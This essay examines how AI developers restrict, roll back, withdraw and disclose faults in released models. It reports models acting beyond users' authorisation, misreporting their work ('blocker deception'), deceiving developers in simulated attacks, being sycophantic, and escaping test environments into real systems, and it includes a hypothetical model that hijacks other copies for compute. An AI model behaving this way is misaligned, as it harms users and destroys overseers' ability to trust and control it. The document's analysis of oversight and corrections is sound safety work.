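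### OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI found a fault of this second kind, in which the model itself oversteps. According to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the company had released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it expected to be much better at working without human help. On September 28 it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra.

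GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The first tested whether the model stayed within what a user had authorised. It sometimes went ahead without asking permission, and used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. The second tested whether the model was honest about its work, and it did not always tell users accurately what it had and had not done.

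The model had also become less likely to give up on a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal about a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and keeping it from being lazy when it meets an obstacle. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), which quotes Jain's remarks, concludes that the model was simply a faulty product and that OpenAI was right not to ship it.

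OpenAI seems to have made the decision alone, after its own researchers raised concerns. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The announcement came a day before the company's annual conference for software developers, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for accepting these consequences but argues that governments should assess models and decide whether they are safe to release. A competitor under the same commercial pressure might have released the model.

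OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra on sale. At launch, it had described the model as better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra had produced about half as many warnings of serious misaligned behavior as Sol. On September 22, six days before the cancellation, OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's results on updated versions of some of its alignment tests. It had therefore run newer tests on a model already in use, although it is unclear whether these included the two that raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra.

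A model that does better than its cancelled successor can still be dangerous. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute published a study in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. The model often appeared to recognise that it was in a simulation, which makes it harder to predict what it would do outside one. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing, still found the results concerning because the model also attacked targets that it had described as real.

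The next day OpenAI updated GPT-6 Astra's safety documentation with information about Dots, its new always-on personal agents, which the model powers. OpenAI had held back one model for overstepping but was giving its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, more opportunity to act on its own, just after outside testers had raised a related concern about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did provide some protection by monitoring the model for misaligned behavior whenever customers use it with tools.

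Jackson reported that OpenAI also planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the base model it had used for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. In the release notes, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company rated the model similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem in a section on "blocker deception". So OpenAI cancelled one model partly because it reported its work less honestly than its predecessor, and seven weeks later released another that was also worse in one aspect of reporting. The two declines may have differed greatly in size, but OpenAI evidently did not cancel GPT-6.1 Astra under a rule that a new model must never be worse than the last.

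### What safety frameworks promise before and after release

Published safety frameworks concentrate on decisions made before release. The research group METR compared 12 of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine included conditions for halting plans to deploy a model, and eight for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had both, and only Cohere had neither.

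Some of these promises are fairly definite. OpenAI promised not to deploy a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it had sufficiently reduced the risks, and to have safeguards in place even during development once a model reached "Critical". Meta promised to stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the company could not reduce the danger.

Companies' promises about models already in use mostly concern testing. Nine of the 12 frameworks cover when or how often the company will evaluate its models, and METR lists the period after deployment as one of the usual times. But none of METR's nine common elements is a commitment to withdraw a model that customers already have, though a company may have written one into its own policy. A promise not to launch a model until its safeguards are ready does not determine what the company will do if those safeguards prove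 inadequate a month after launch.

Anthropic assesses models after release. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* covers Mythos 5, which customers were already using, and considers harm from their use of it as well as from Anthropic's own. The company also revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for help with new biological and chemical weapons. All 12 frameworks in METR's comparison allow for updates. A fair assessment of an older model should state which version of the thresholds it applies, since a change in the result may come from new evidence or from a new threshold.

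Many limits in these frameworks also concern what a model can do, but the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was how it behaved. The version of OpenAI's framework that METR examined tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Deceiving users about completed work is not one of those categories, so OpenAI may have gone beyond its formal halting rule when it cancelled the model. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards, as the framework permits.

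### Choosing a response and a date to review it

A developer rarely knows for certain that an older product has a fault, and a restriction has costs of its own. A simple rule is to restrict the product when

p × H × r > C

where p is the chance that the product has the flaw, H is the harm it does per day if it has, r is the share of that harm the restriction would remove, and C is the daily cost of the restriction, including the cost to customers. Subtracting C from the left-hand side gives the expected net benefit per day, which makes it possible to compare responses.

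The appointment assistant can illustrate this decision, using invented figures in thousands of dollars. After a few tests, the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the older model has the calendar fault. If it does, missed appointments cost patients and clinics 100 a day. Withdrawing the model would remove all of the harm but cost 40 a day, because clinics would have to take bookings by phone. A filter that blocks most cancellations unless a person confirms them would remove 80% of the harm and cost 5 a day.

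Later tests raise the chance to 90%. The developer also learns that hospitals use the model to schedule cancer scans, which raises the possible harm to 300 a day.

| | Full withdrawal (r = 1, C = 40) | Filter (r = 0.8, C = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3, H = 100 | 30 − 40 = −10 | 24 − 5 = 19 |
| p = 0.9, H = 300 | 270 − 40 = 230 | 216 − 5 = 211 |

With the initial figures, withdrawal does more harm than good and the filter is clearly better. Withdrawal is better with the later figures because the 20% of harm that gets past the filter outweighs the extra disruption withdrawal causes. This happens when p × H exceeds 175. If H is 100, p × H cannot exceed 100 even if the fault is certain, so the developer can install the filter at once without waiting for more tests.

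Having a good replacement also changes the answer. If the developer had a repaired model ready, withdrawing the old one might cost only 10 a day. Withdrawal would then have a net benefit of 20 even with the original figures, slightly more than the filter.

When several companies share a weakness that criminals can exploit, the rule may lead each to keep its product on sale even though withdrawing all of them would bring a net benefit. Suppose each of the three developers in the earlier example is 90% sure of the danger, and the attacks cost victims 300 a day in total. If one developer withdraws its model, most criminals switch to the other two, so r may be only 0.1. The expected benefit of withdrawing is then 27 a day and the cost is 40, so each developer acting alone keeps its product on sale. If all three withdraw, the expected benefit is 270 a day and the combined cost is 120, a net gain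 of 150 a day.

In practice, p and H are often guesses, and H is hardest to estimate for disasters that have never happened. When the harm would be irreversible, a developer may reasonably act on a lower p than the rule suggests, since it can restore the product later. The developer also bears much of C, while most of H falls on other people, so a company that counts only its own losses will restrict its products too rarely.

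Whatever the developer chooses, it should set a date to review its decision, name someone to do the review, and decide in advance which results would lead it to lift or tighten the restriction. The US order against Fable 5 did not set a review date.

Suppose the developer of the appointment model installs the filter on Monday and sets a review for Friday. If the fault would show up in 3% of runs, 20 runs without a failure lower p from 0.3 to about 0.19. The filter still prevents about 15 a day in expected harm at a cost of 5, so it should stay. After 100 runs without a failure, p is about 0.02 and the expected benefit is only 1.6 a day, so the developer can remove the filter.

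## Ways to restrict, roll back or withdraw a model

A developer has many options between installing a filter and withdrawing a model altogether. *Deployment Corrections*, a September 2023 paper by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, sets them out. A "deployment correction" is a change a developer makes to a model, or to people's access to it, after release. The paper adapted the idea from how cybersecurity teams respond to break-ins, and took many of the measures from earlier work on models that could cause extreme harm. It concentrates on catastrophes, but developers have since used several of its measures against much smaller problems.

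### The range of measures

The paper has five groups of measures: restricting particular users, limiting how much people can use a model, restricting what the model can do, restricting what people may use it for, and shutting it down. The table below splits up some of these groups and adds changes to a model's standing instructions, which the paper does not list, and rollback, which the paper treats mainly as a fallback for customers. The times are rough estimates for a model that runs on the developer's own computers.

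| Measure | What the developer changes | How fast it works | What it leaves exposed | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block certain users | The accounts or internet addresses that the service accepts | Minutes | Everyone else's misuse, and blocked users who open new accounts | Unblock them |
| Admit only approved users | The same settings, but everyone not on a list loses access | Minutes if the list exists, days if not | Misuse by approved users or through their accounts | Reopen access, perhaps in stages |
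| Limit volume | The number of requests, users or apps allowed | Minutes | Harm that takes only a few requests | Raise the limit |
| Change the standing instructions | The text the model receives with each conversation | Hours | The underlying fault, because the model is the same | Restore the old text |
| Filter requests or answers | A separate program that checks them | Hours for a simple rule, weeks for a new classifier | Whatever the filter misses | Loosen or remove the filter |
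| Retrain the model | The weights | Weeks or longer | Abilities that the training hides but does not remove | Return to the old weights |
| Remove tools | The model's links to browsers, calendars and other software | Minutes to hours | Harmful text, which needs no tools | Restore the links |
| Forbid certain uses | The terms of use, or the places that offer the model | Hours to announce, longer to enforce | Uses the developer cannot see | Change the terms back |
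| Roll back | The version that answers requests | About a day | Faults the older version shares | Release a repaired version |
| Shut down | Whether the model answers at all | Hours | Copies the developer does not control | Restart the model after testing |

Blocking users works best when the developer knows who is causing the trouble. Otherwise, the developer can cut off everyone except approved customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 when the model returned in June 2026. Sometimes approved customers may have to be cut off too. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, attackers use one company's leaked model to write jailbreaks for another company's model. The second company considers keeping access for approved customers but decides against it because the attackers could break into their accounts.

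A volume limit slows harm that depends on scale, such as a flood of false news stories. It does little against someone who needs a single good answer, such as a recipe for poison. It can also cripple automated products, which send far more requests than a person does.

The paper suggests filters for computer viruses and for the genetic sequences of biological viruses. Fable 5 has had such filters since its launch, and an older model answers the requests they block. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could also switch models when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, regardless of which model the user had chosen, according to Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Filters can hinder legitimate users. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) describes how Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model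 to defend itself after a commercial model refused to help.

Retraining changes the model itself, but it takes longer, and the developer has to check that it has not caused new faults. It may also be less effective than it appears. The paper points out that a common method, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, steers it away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them. A jailbreak may therefore get the model to give those answers again.

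Removing a tool can be more precise. The developer of the clinic's appointment assistant could stop the model from deleting calendar entries while still letting it read them and suggest times. Patients would keep their appointments, although the model might still give false reports of its work. Developers can also combine measures, for example by giving outside auditors the full model and everyone else a restricted one.

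### The four stages of a response

*Deployment Corrections* divides a developer's work into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. One of its invented cases covers all four.

A user tells one copy of a model to develop a universal antiviral drug. The copy needs more computing power, so it hacks the channel that carries requests to the other copies and replaces some customers' questions with parts of its own problem. At 1 a.m., the share of the model's replies that have nothing to do with what customers asked jumps to about 15%. It stays there until 2 a.m. and then rises to about 30% by 3 a.m.

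The developer's system automatically shuts off access for everyone except a short list of essential customers if users mark 3% of replies as unsatisfactory. But most replies go straight to other software, so people see only about one in ten of the bad ones. When 15% of replies are wrong, complaints can reach only 1.5%, so the shutdown doesn't happen until about 3 a.m., two hours after the trouble began. A developer therefore needs more than one source of warnings. The paper also recommends regular tests of released models, automatic checks on their inputs and outputs, and reports from outside researchers.

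By 5 a.m. the security team has worked out that the stray replies all concern biology and that the system has been hacked. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader consults the written response plan and shuts the model down without waiting for permission. Tests later show that the model itself did the hacking. The company keeps it offline and does not restore an earlier version, because it does not yet know whether earlier versions could do the same.

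Most of this depended on someone having already chosen the limit, listed the essential customers and given the team leader authority to act. The paper compares this authority to the Andon cord on Toyota's production lines, which any worker can pull to stop the line. It recommends a low threshold for mild measures such as filters and a high one for shutdown. A false alarm does much more harm when it takes a whole product offline, and staff who see too many false alarms start to ignore alarms.

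When a developer carries out a recall, it has to contain the harm and then fix the cause. If a user is designing a dangerous virus with the model's help, closing the account may contain the problem, unless the user has already shared the design. The developer still has to keep the model from helping other people do the same, which may take weeks of retraining and testing. Before restoring the model, the developer should have the fix tested, preferably by outsiders, and find out why its earlier tests missed the danger.

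### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI published a review after rolling back an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It had released the update over two days, April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company acknowledged that such behavior could affect people's mental health or make them rely on the model too much.

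The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy under control.

OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked whether malicious users could do direct harm with the model. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. This was weak evidence, because people who give agreeable answers a thumbs-up will probably also prefer an agreeable model in a test. The most useful warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, some of whom said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released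 it anyway, and later said this was "the wrong call".

By Sunday, user feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, April 28, it began switching ChatGPT back to the previous version of GPT-4o. The switch took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

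OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o fairly easily because it ran the model on a service it controlled and still had the older, more balanced version. Staff had already been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but some people still had the faulty version for several days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A rollback cannot undo advice that people have already followed.

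OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, but it promised to explain even small updates in future, including their known limitations. No law required any of this. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was dishonest about its work and disregarded users' limits, which is consistent with the company's promise to block releases.

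### Google's partial withdrawal of Gemma

A developer can also remove a model from one place and leave it available elsewhere. In autumn 2025, Google's Gemma model made up criminal allegations against US senator Marsha Blackburn, with links to fake news articles about them. Blackburn published a letter of complaint to Google's chief executive on October 31. Within hours, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*).

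After Google took Gemma off a public website, software developers could still use it through the company's API, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). Gemma is also an open-weight model, so downloaded copies kept working. Google said it had never meant consumers to use Gemma for factual questions. If such use was the main problem, removing the model from the website was a sensible remedy, because it kept out many people who might take its answers for facts.

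But Google's decision did not change the model. An app built on Gemma might still produce the same allegations, which would be just as damaging to the person accused. A partial withdrawal works better when the danger depends on who is using the model than when the fault is in the model itself. Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google again on November 21, and her office complained in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025) that the company had not given a meaningful reply.

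### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Google could not have recalled the downloaded copies of Gemma. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the release of open weights as irreversible.

In April 2024, a team of Microsoft researchers in Beijing published an open-weight model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later. They said they had "accidentally missed" a safety test that Microsoft requires before publication, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had by then downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. Two of the three versions the team announced on Hugging Face had a licence that lets people copy and share them freely.

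OctoAI, a company that ran models for other businesses, had also moved quickly. According to its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, it was already offering the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" when Microsoft withdrew it. A customer who heard that Microsoft had withdrawn WizardLM 2 might not have realised that this was the same model.

Copies also multiply because people adapt them. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and March 2026, from which someone had deliberately removed the safety training. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 for each original, which run more easily on ordinary computers. Other people usually make the copies and post them under their own accounts, so the copies remain when the original is taken down. Others had made about 1,800 compressed copies from one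 account's 192 models.

Models banned from one website can move to another. After Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, banned deepfakes of real people, about 5,000 deepfake models moved to Hugging Face, according to reporting cited in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined models that users of the forum 4chan shared for making fake nude images. Almost all were available from a single archive, and 63% of the models there had disappeared from their original site at least once. This figure probably overstates how often deleted models survive, because the archive exists to preserve them and would not include a model that vanished completely.

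Taking a model off a hosting site can make it harder to find and use. In October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose creator had removed its safety training and advertised it for "offensive cyber", or hacking. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that similar models stayed up, including some by the same person, and that the company did not explain why. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering such models to everyone was a different matter.

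Some evidence suggests that convenience affects how widely models are used. 10a Labs found that the number of apps published each month that used models without safety training rose from about 30 in mid-2024 to at least 140 by late 2025. The rise began as Ollama, a service that makes it easy to install models, was maturing, and before a new tool caused a jump in the number of modified models. About 43% of the apps mentioned Ollama in their documentation, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. The timing does not prove that Ollama caused the growth. It does suggest that removing a model from the most convenient sites would put off some casual users, although a skilled attacker would look for another copy.

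The developer of a faulty open-weight model can publish a repaired version and ask people to switch, but it cannot make them. This makes testing before release especially important. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends checking what a model can do after someone has deliberately retrained it to cause harm. It also recommends research on tracing harmful models that are already in circulation.

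### What a withdrawal breaks

Even when a developer can switch a model off, doing so may cause harm, most immediately by leaving work unfinished. Suppose a doctor is ill and a clinic's AI assistant is moving 40 appointments to another week. It has cancelled all 40 and rebooked 15 when the developer shuts the model down. Twenty-five patients now have no appointment, and the clinic may not know which ones.

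The developer could refuse new tasks but let the assistant finish those it has started. That would be a bad idea if the assistant was causing the harm, for example by deleting other patients' appointments to make room. It would then be better to stop the assistant at once and give the clinic a record of every change it had made, so that a receptionist could finish the job.

Replacing one version of a model with another can break some products that were tuned to the original. A software firm may have spent weeks adjusting its instructions until its assistant handled dates and cancellations correctly. Another version may respond differently to the same instructions, even if it is better at most tasks. Milder measures can cause similar trouble. If a developer reduces the amount of text a model can take in at once, requests that exceed the new limit will fail.

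OpenAI offers some models in dated versions that don't change, and also under names that always refer to its latest model. When it moved one such name, "chat-latest", to a newer model in October 2026, it advised businesses to build their products on other models. But a fixed version is not always available. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew "chatgpt-4o-latest" from its API with about three months' notice, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. Wu notes that the most recent fixed version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024, so a business that had tuned its product to a later version had to adapt it.

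People can also become attached to a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users, then brought GPT-4o back within days after protests. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts on the social network X about the removal. About 13% described practical dependence, such as work routines built around the model, and about 27% described an emotional bond. One person who had used GPT-4o in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow". Many people also objected that OpenAI had taken away their choice.

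OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, with two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, that newer models had become warmer and easier to customise, and that the API would not change for the time being (OpenAI, 2026). The protests were nevertheless larger than in August. Some users tried to build their own substitutes (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

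Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship with the model, and 28% argued that nothing could replace it. Both studies looked only at people who used the protest's hashtag (381 accounts in Lai's and 6,270 in Wu's), so neither can show how most users felt.

OpenAI had described GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance, though it did not present the retirement of GPT-4o as an emergency. When a developer withdraws a model because it encourages such reliance, the people most at risk from the model may also suffer most if it suddenly disappears. Advance notice and a gradual transition might help them, but both would prolong their exposure to the danger.

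### Cautions about emergency shutdown

*Deployment Corrections* argues that AI models need emergency shutdowns, as nuclear reactors, stock exchanges and lifts already have. But it warns that shutting down a model is more likely than a targeted restriction to seriously harm customers, and in some industries could cause deaths. A cautious developer may also lose business to a rival that leaves a similar model running, so the paper suggests that regulation, industry standards or financial incentives may be necessary.

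Early shutdowns were easier because few people depended on the models. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it made things up. By contrast, GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI first removed it. The paper warns that companies may become less willing to withdraw a model as more products rely on it.

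It therefore advises developers to agree on fallbacks with customers whose work is critical to safety. A fallback might be an older model, ordinary software or a person who can take over. But having a fallback does not make every use acceptable. For a decision such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, the paper suggests that limiting AI's role from the start may be safer.

Contracts can create pressure to restore a model too soon. If a developer has promised customers 99.9% uptime, its service can be down for only about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. The paper recommends that contracts include exceptions for emergencies and explicitly allow the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It also recommends an extremely high bar for restoring a model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe. If the developer cannot reliably repair such a model, it should consider retiring it permanently.

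## Warning other developers

A developer that finds a danger and restricts its own products has solved only part of the problem if competitors' products share it. The developer can also send another company or an authority a risk notice, which describes the danger, the products affected and what to do. Six large companies have agreed on a private channel for some of these warnings. In the best-documented cases of 2026, however, the news went out in a blog post, through a testing supplier, and in an email to a public inbox.

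### When a finding concerns another developer

The clearest reason to warn a competitor is that the same technique works on both models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that one of them combined simple, publicly known techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. The other two apparently resisted the techniques better, so a developer that receives a warning still has to test its own model.

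A developer also has reason to warn others that share its supplier or training data. The developer may not know who they are, but a supplier has a list of its customers, so the quickest way to reach them may be to tell the supplier and ask it to warn the others.

Other developers may also be about to reach the same dangerous capability. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, noted in written testimony to the US Congress that the leading models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all scored around 80% on the same programming test at the start of the year (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026). If one company finds a dangerous capability in an unreleased model, its closest competitors may be only months behind. A warning gives them time to test for the capability and prepare safeguards. But it also shows them that the capability is achievable, so the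 notice should describe the danger and leave out how the model was trained.

### What a useful notice contains

Suppose the developer of the clinic's appointment assistant traces the calendar fault to a set of training exercises. It bought them from a contractor that also supplies a competitor, and it decides to warn that competitor. A useful notice would have seven parts:

| Part | Invented example | What the competitor can do with it |
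|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | Any model trained on the contractor's 2025 office exercises | Work out which of its models to test |
| Conditions | The calendar is full, and the model can delete entries by itself | Work out which customers are at risk |
| Severity | Patients miss appointments, including urgent scans, without warning | Decide how fast to act |
| Confidence | Certain for the sender's two models, a guess for anyone else's | Decide whether to act before testing |
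| A test | 100 runs with full calendars, comparing each calendar with the model's report | Check its own models |
| A remedy | For now, have a person confirm each cancellation; later, retrain the model | Protect customers while it prepares a repair |
| Publication date | In 14 days | Finish the first repairs and prepare its own announcement |

Severity and confidence need separate entries because a single rating of "medium" could mean a probable nuisance or an unlikely disaster. Severity is H and confidence is p in the rule for restricting a product. Suppose the competitor's assistant would also do harm worth 100 a day if it had the fault, and a filter would remove 80% of that harm at a cost of 5 a day. If the competitor thinks there is a 5% chance of the fault, the filter prevents an expected harm of only 4 a day, so it is not worth installing. If a credible notice raises the chance to 30%,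 the filter prevents an expected harm of 24 a day, and the competitor should install it on the day the notice arrives and run the tests afterwards.

Nobody could do much harm with a notice about the calendar fault. A notice about a jailbreak is more dangerous, because the test it contains consists of the prompts that get past the safeguards, and anyone who obtains the notice can use them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

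The sender can reduce this danger by giving different readers different amounts of detail. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, may tell affected developers more than it tells the public. It may also withhold some of the attack prompts from the developer. This lets it check later whether the developer has fixed the underlying weakness or has only blocked the examples it received.

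### Delayed publication

Software security researchers have long dealt with this danger by delaying publication. The person who finds a flaw tells the affected companies privately, gives them a limited time to fix it, and then publishes. Since 1988 a US organisation, CERT/CC, has coordinated this process when a flaw affects several companies. It receives the report, helps the companies arrange their fixes, and publishes an advisory when the fixes are out.

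Without a deadline for public disclosure, a company can leave a flaw unfixed and rely on nobody else finding it. But if the deadline is very short, attackers may learn of the flaw before the company can repair it. Transluce generally waits no more than 60 days after telling the developer before it discloses a flaw publicly, though it will agree to wait longer if the developer is making an honest effort to fix the problem.

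A single deadline is harder to set when several developers share a flaw. Suppose two of them can block a jailbreak within a week and the third needs two months. Publishing the jailbreak after a week would put the third company's customers in danger. Waiting two months gives the details more time to leak, and an attacker who notices that two models have started refusing a prompt may try it on the third. The coordinator could announce after a week that a flaw exists and hold back the details until the last developer has finished.

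Secrecy makes less sense for faults that attackers cannot exploit. Transluce reserves its 60-day practice for security vulnerabilities, which it defines as reproducible flaws that have a feasible technical fix and that malicious people could soon use to do real harm. It treats sycophancy, deception and most other behavioral flaws case by case. One factor is whether publicity would help customers choose a safer product without helping attackers much.

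The calendar fault would belong in this second category. If the developer kept it secret for 60 days, clinics that could have been checking their calendars would keep losing appointments. A delay of a few days might still be worthwhile if the developer used the time to install the filter.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies launched in July 2023, runs the main standing arrangement for developers to warn each other. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that every member had signed the agreement. Before that, the Forum had handled some warnings less formally, such as when it helped notify researchers at the other companies after Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

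The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks or planted training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including information about who is behind the attempts.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

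A developer with a development-stage risk could use the agreement to warn a competitor for any of the three reasons. But the calendar fault would probably be too minor. The Forum defines vulnerabilities to include flaws in a model's "intended functionality", but says the agreement is narrow and meant for serious risks to national security and public safety.

The agreement is voluntary and gives members a confidential channel and legal arrangements meant to keep them within competition law. The Forum's public descriptions mention no duty to send or act on a particular warning, and no deadline for sending one.

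Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive through it only for certain safety and security purposes. The Forum's May 2026 paper, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine, including repairing a company's own systems, improving its safeguards and designing tests. These limits make it safer to warn a competitor, because the competitor may not use the warning to build a better product. But warning customers is not among the nine purposes, so a member that learned of a danger through the Forum might need the sender's permission, or results from its own tests, before it told the businesses that build on its model.

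In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged the kinds of information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum said this had helped members make their models safer. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests whose purpose could be legitimate or harmful.

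Outsiders cannot check how well the channel works. The Forum has not published the number of warnings, an example of one, or the usual time between finding a problem and sending a warning. It also has not said whether a warning has ever led a member to restrict or withdraw a product. The Forum has good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, but it could publish a yearly count of warnings and repairs without helping attackers much. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for figures on how much members use the channel.

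Another limit is that SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Chinese developers such as Alibaba are not members of the Forum. The Forum plans to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of the most advanced models.

The Forum's May 2026 paper also distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of warnings and lessons, mostly before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting means formally telling an authority that a defined event has happened, usually because a law requires it. Incident response means containing the harm, fixing the cause and recovering. A developer that finds a jailbreak and tells its competitors is sharing information. If a criminal then uses the jailbreak against a hospital, the developer may have to report an incident, and its response would include closing the criminal's account and improving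 its safeguards.

According to the Forum, companies will share less if a warning to a competitor can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. That is plausible, though the Forum's members also benefit from fewer reporting duties. Completely separating warnings from reporting duties would leave regulators unaware of dangers that several companies already know about. Meserole made a more modest request to Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under competition and export control law.

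### Irregular and the four developers

In summer 2026, four of the Forum's six members learned that using the same supplier had given them the same problem. The supplier, Irregular, is a security company that tests how well AI models can hack. It had left a test environment connected to the internet, although the models' instructions said they had no internet access. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google then got into the systems of real organisations, in many cases mistaking them for part of the exercise.

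Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) dates the incidents to May, while Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of Anthropic's own incidents to April. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company usually completes such tests within about 48 to 72 hours. But neither Irregular nor Anthropic noticed the open connection until late July.

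| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models escaped a different test and got into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 23–24 | Anthropic searches its own test records, stops its hacking tests and finds three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic tells Irregular and contacts the three affected organisations |
| July 29 | Irregular tells OpenAI |
| Late July | Irregular tells the other affected developers |
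| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its account |
| August 4 | OpenAI publishes its account |
| By August 7 | Meta confirms that its model was involved |
| September 18 | Google confirms three incidents, after the Wall Street Journal reports them |

Irregular later said, accurately, that it had notified the developers in late July, but it had itself learned of the problem from a customer. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs only because OpenAI had published its account of the Hugging Face incident. As a result, OpenAI heard about another incident involving its own models eight days after its announcement.

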